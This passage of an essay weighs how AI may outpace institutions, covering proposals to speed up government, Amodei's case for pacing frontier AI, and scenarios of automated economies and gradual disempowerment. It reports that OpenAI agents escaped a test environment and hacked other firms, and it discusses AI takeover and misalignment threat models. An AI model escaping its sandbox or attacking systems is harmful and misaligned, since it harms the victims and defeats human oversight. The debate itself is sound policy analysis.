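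Neither condition is certain. MacAskill and Moorhouse themselves expect slower gains in fields that need slow experiments, such as drug development. Testing a COVID-19 vaccine, for example, took far longer than designing it. Genewein and colleagues conservatively estimate that effective computing grows tenfold a year, but they say current methods may equally well reach their limits by the end of the decade.

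To illustrate the third premise, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 happening within ten years. The Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, wrote that if the Americans had had to decide in 24 hours, they would probably have chosen a much riskier course. The danger comes from people staying at their normal speed while everything else speeds up, as if they were awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day.

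The fourth premise may be the strongest, because it doesn't depend on exactly how fast AI improves. The United States and China might agree today to share the benefits of superintelligence no matter who develops it first, since a guaranteed 20% of the benefits is better than a 20% chance of getting them all. Once one country has developed it, that country has no reason to agree. Similarly, someone could use moderately capable AI to seize power, and would then control the more capable AI that was supposed to help everyone else.

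Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) describes tools that people could build early. An AI negotiator could look for a deal using both sides' secrets while keeping them completely confidential, and an AI weapons inspector could check a site without leaking what it found. Small gains in timing might matter a lot. If AI made it possible to design a dangerous virus in month 20 but to screen for such viruses only in month 22, bringing the screening forward by three months would close the gap.

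Forethought admits that some of these tools could help small cliques take and keep power. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt (2025), in *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security*, also consider whether speeding up useful applications might bring dangerous AI sooner. A more basic problem is that governments facing unfamiliar technology would need conditional and long-range forecasts, the kinds on which AI has the weakest record.

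Governments would also have to use the tools. *The AI Adoption Gap* (Vaintrob, 2025) reports that private job advertisements in the United States were four times as likely as public ones to involve AI. It argues that agencies that adopt AI slowly now may rush to adopt it after a crisis, with less testing. Rushed adoption might resemble the use of a language model to find "munchable" contracts. One of Vaintrob's remedies is to prepare teams of experts who could join the government in an emergency. A commenter on LessWrong replied that such teams would face the same approvals, procurement rules and staff training that cause the delay now. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) found that adoption had since sped up, but mostly in a few large agencies.

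The case for faster institutions would be stronger if agencies that use AI reached decisions sooner without courts overturning more of them. Many departments could check this now from their own records. The case would be weaker if scientific progress stayed at its usual pace while the amount of AI research multiplied.

### The case for slower AI

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, agrees that institutions are too slow. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, he compared legislators to Tolkien's Treebeard, a talking tree who takes a day to say hello. He wanted medicines approved faster than the typical seven or eight years, because AI could overwhelm regulators with promising drugs. To restrain AI itself, he proposed mandatory outside testing and a government power to block the release of dangerous models.

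On July 28 more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies went further, publishing a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". According to Fortune (2026), the signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*), but they didn't ask for an immediate slowdown.

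A company that wants to slow down AI development has a reason not to do it alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this situation to the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two companies each value the outcome at 3 if both slow down and at 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 1. Each does better by racing no matter what the other does, so both race and end up with 2 instead of 3. An enforceable agreement would solve this, but the companies would need a way to check that nobody was cheating.

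A week before the letter, OpenAI had revealed that its agents had escaped a test environment and hacked at least two other companies, one of which was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. In September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave this incident as one of his two reasons for slowing down. He fears that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group of agents could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. His other reason is that AI has begun to speed up its own development. He proposes three steps:

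1. AI companies give outside evaluators the same continuing access as employees, so that they can check safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step, which would not slow development by itself but would make it possible to check later promises. Amodei thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023, when researchers could learn little about dangerous models from the weak ones they had. He now thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace* lists alignment, testing and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) among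 the work he wants companies to do in that time.

Slowing AI can partly substitute for speeding up an institution's decisions. If AI changes the situation every six months and a law takes three years, the situation changes six times before the law takes effect. Halving the pace of AI would reduce this to three, as would passing the law in half the time. Slowing AI avoids cutting consultations or appeals, though it also delays AI's benefits. But Amodei's slowdown of a year or two is short by the standards of government. After US regulators required a single record of share orders, brokers took eight years to start reporting to it. The slowdown would therefore probably help safety researchers much more than legislators.

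MacAskill and Moorhouse also discuss slowing down, but one of their suggestions is to speed up work on AI software early. That would leave less room for improvement when AI started to improve itself, so the fastest period would be less extreme. If Amodei is right that AI has already started to improve itself, it is probably too late for that plan.

Governments have been less enthusiastic about a slowdown than the companies. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto Romero reports that President Trump rejected one, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". He also quotes the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, which called Amodei's proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI development. Each side apparently expects a slowdown to help the other, which is the same problem the companies face, but neither objection shows that racing is safe.

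Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself. He agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but points out that Anthropic is ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares to the public. A limit on everyone's progress could help it stay ahead. Amodei may still be right about the danger, but this potential advantage is a good reason to have a public regulator set the limits.

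The case for slowing down would be stronger if the first evaluators to work inside the companies found serious faults that developers could fix with more time. It would be weaker if developers took the time and the faults remained, or if a company that hadn't agreed to any limits caught up while the others waited.

### An economy without people

Institutions fast enough to keep up with AI might still stop serving people. In *Ascended Economy?* (2016), the blogger Scott Alexander imagines a company that makes batteries for electric cars. Its inventor wants to help humanity, its workers have families to support, its chief executive wants a yacht, and a mother buys one of the cars to take her child to football. The company then replaces the inventor and the chief executive with algorithms and the workers with robots. An automated fund buys the shares, and the batteries go into lorries that carry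 raw materials to other automated companies. Each change is good for profits, but if companies everywhere make the same changes, the economy can keep growing without benefiting anyone.

Alexander objected to his own story on the grounds that the first companies had to sell to people, and later companies to those companies, so all production should trace back to something a person wants. He then thought of two possible exceptions. One company could turn steel into mining robots while another used the robots to mine steel, and the two could trade with each other forever. Small distortions could also compound along a chain of suppliers. If each of a hundred companies serves 99% of the purpose of the one it supplies, only about 37% of the original purpose remains (0.99¹⁰⁰).

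He didn't expect either to happen, because he thought superintelligence would arrive before such an economy could form. The first commenter on the essay added that nobody can replace billions of consumers the way a company replaces its managers, and that the economy can only change as fast as people put AI in charge of things.

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021), the AI safety researcher Andrew Critch described a "production web", a scenario in which competition, rather than an accident, leads to disaster. Companies adopt AI managers because they are faster, and companies that wait for human approval lose business. The automated companies increasingly trade with each other, in ways too quick and complicated for regulators to follow. Eventually they use up things that people need and machines don't, such as drinking water and oxygen. No company intends this, and closing one would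 only make room for a competitor.

Paul Christiano, who also works on AI alignment, replied that the story seems to require AI that doesn't do what its owners want, because AI that did would warn them of the danger and help them avoid it. His reply is strong when an owner can solve the problem alone, but weaker when everyone has to act together. An honest AI could tell a fishing company that its fleet is overfishing, but the company would gain little by stopping while its competitors carried on. The production web is therefore partly an argument for the negotiation and verification tools that Forethought wants.

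It would be better evidence for these forecasts if automated companies kept expanding while people's consumption fell, or if regulators could no longer stop those companies from doing obvious harm. Growing trade between automated companies wouldn't be enough to confirm the forecasts, since companies in many industries already sell mostly to other companies.

### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, extends the argument from companies to governments and culture. Its main steps are:

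1. Institutions serve people partly because people vote and buy things, and partly because institutions need people's work, taxes and cooperation.
2. AI will make people less and less necessary.
3. Competition will push institutions to replace people with AI.
4. Once institutions no longer need people, votes and purchases won't be enough to keep them serving people.

People could then lose control of their future without any AI seizing power. As MacAskill and Moorhouse summarise the argument, people might gradually and voluntarily hand over influence because AI is more competent. Each step could be sensible even if nobody would have chosen the total effect.

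Some evidence supports the first step. Even dictators need soldiers and officials, who can desert them. Regulators also protected investors much sooner after the Flash Crash than Australia's government helped Robodebt's victims.

Oil provides a partial test of the last step, because a government funded by oil revenue needs its people's taxes less. Michael Ross (2001) found that states dependent on oil exports tended to be less democratic. But Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) followed countries over long periods and found no general tendency for growing resource income to make them less democratic. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and still is. Pensioners are another encouraging case, since many democracies treat them well even though few employers need their labour. Neither case is decisive, because Norway still needs workers and soldiers and most pensioners have children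 who work, while AI could remove all of these forms of dependence at once.

In 2025 Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, raised an objection much like Christiano's. If developers can cheaply make each AI do what its user wants, people can ask their own AI how to protect their interests, and those who own capital should keep their wealth. Someone with no savings whose labour nobody needs would get equally good advice but have little power to act on it, except by voting. Their protection would therefore depend largely on whether elections can still change what a government does.

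A ministry that uses AI forecasts still needs officials to carry out its decisions, and those officials can refuse unlawful orders. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that an automated army and bureaucracy would let a ruler govern without anyone's support. Using AI to advise officials is therefore much safer than using it to replace them, even if it saves less time.

Governments could watch for gradual disempowerment by tracking how much of their revenue comes from taxes on wages. If that share fell a long way while schools, pensions and voting rights held up, the fourth step of the argument would probably be wrong. If services got worse first for the people whose work had lost its value, and elections didn't reverse this, Kulveit and colleagues would probably be right. No country has yet replaced enough human work to test this.

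### Absorbing AI gradually

Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi class AI with markets and bureaucracies as a social technology, and they distrust forecasts of a sudden break. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they suggest that the "Singularity", the moment when technology is supposed to transform human life, began two centuries ago with the Industrial Revolution. New machines helped transform society, but people also developed bureaucracies and large markets that let them organise work on a new scale. Farrell and Shalizi expect AI to relieve some problems, worsen others and create new ones.

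Developers who train a statistical model to do well on average accept worse results in rare situations. People with unusual circumstances are therefore likely to suffer most, perhaps with no warning that the model is unreliable in their case. Faster analysis won't fix this. Someone has to notice the people affected and give them a way to object.

A technology that society eventually absorbs can still do harm in the meantime. Richard Arkwright opened his first water-powered cotton mill in 1771, but Britain didn't appoint professional factory inspectors until 1833. Farrell and Shalizi call for the kind of social and political coordination that earlier stages of industrialisation needed, and they don't claim that institutions will adapt by themselves.

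The best evidence that societies will absorb AI gradually is how slowly organisations change. American factories got only about half their power from electric motors around 1920, some four decades after the first power stations opened. AI may be following a similar path, since coding tools have so far increased developers' activity much more than they have increased software releases. Genewein and colleagues also do not rule out that AI will be a "normal technology", no more disruptive than the internet or smartphones.

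But the price of AI may fall much faster than the price of electricity did. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed task will fall at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a task that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and less than $1,000 in ten, even if the best models stopped improving. Slow adoption also gives an institution little protection against other people's AI, such as the agents that broke into Hugging Face.

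Measuring how long most organisations take to start using a new AI ability after it appears would help settle the matter. The history of electricity is a good guide to hospitals and courts if they take decades, but not if they take two or three years. AI companies adopt their own tools first, so a break with the past should appear there before anywhere else. AI companies could also speed up sharply while courts adopt AI as slowly as factories adopted electric motors, in which case the courts would have the problem that MacAskill and Moorhouse describe.
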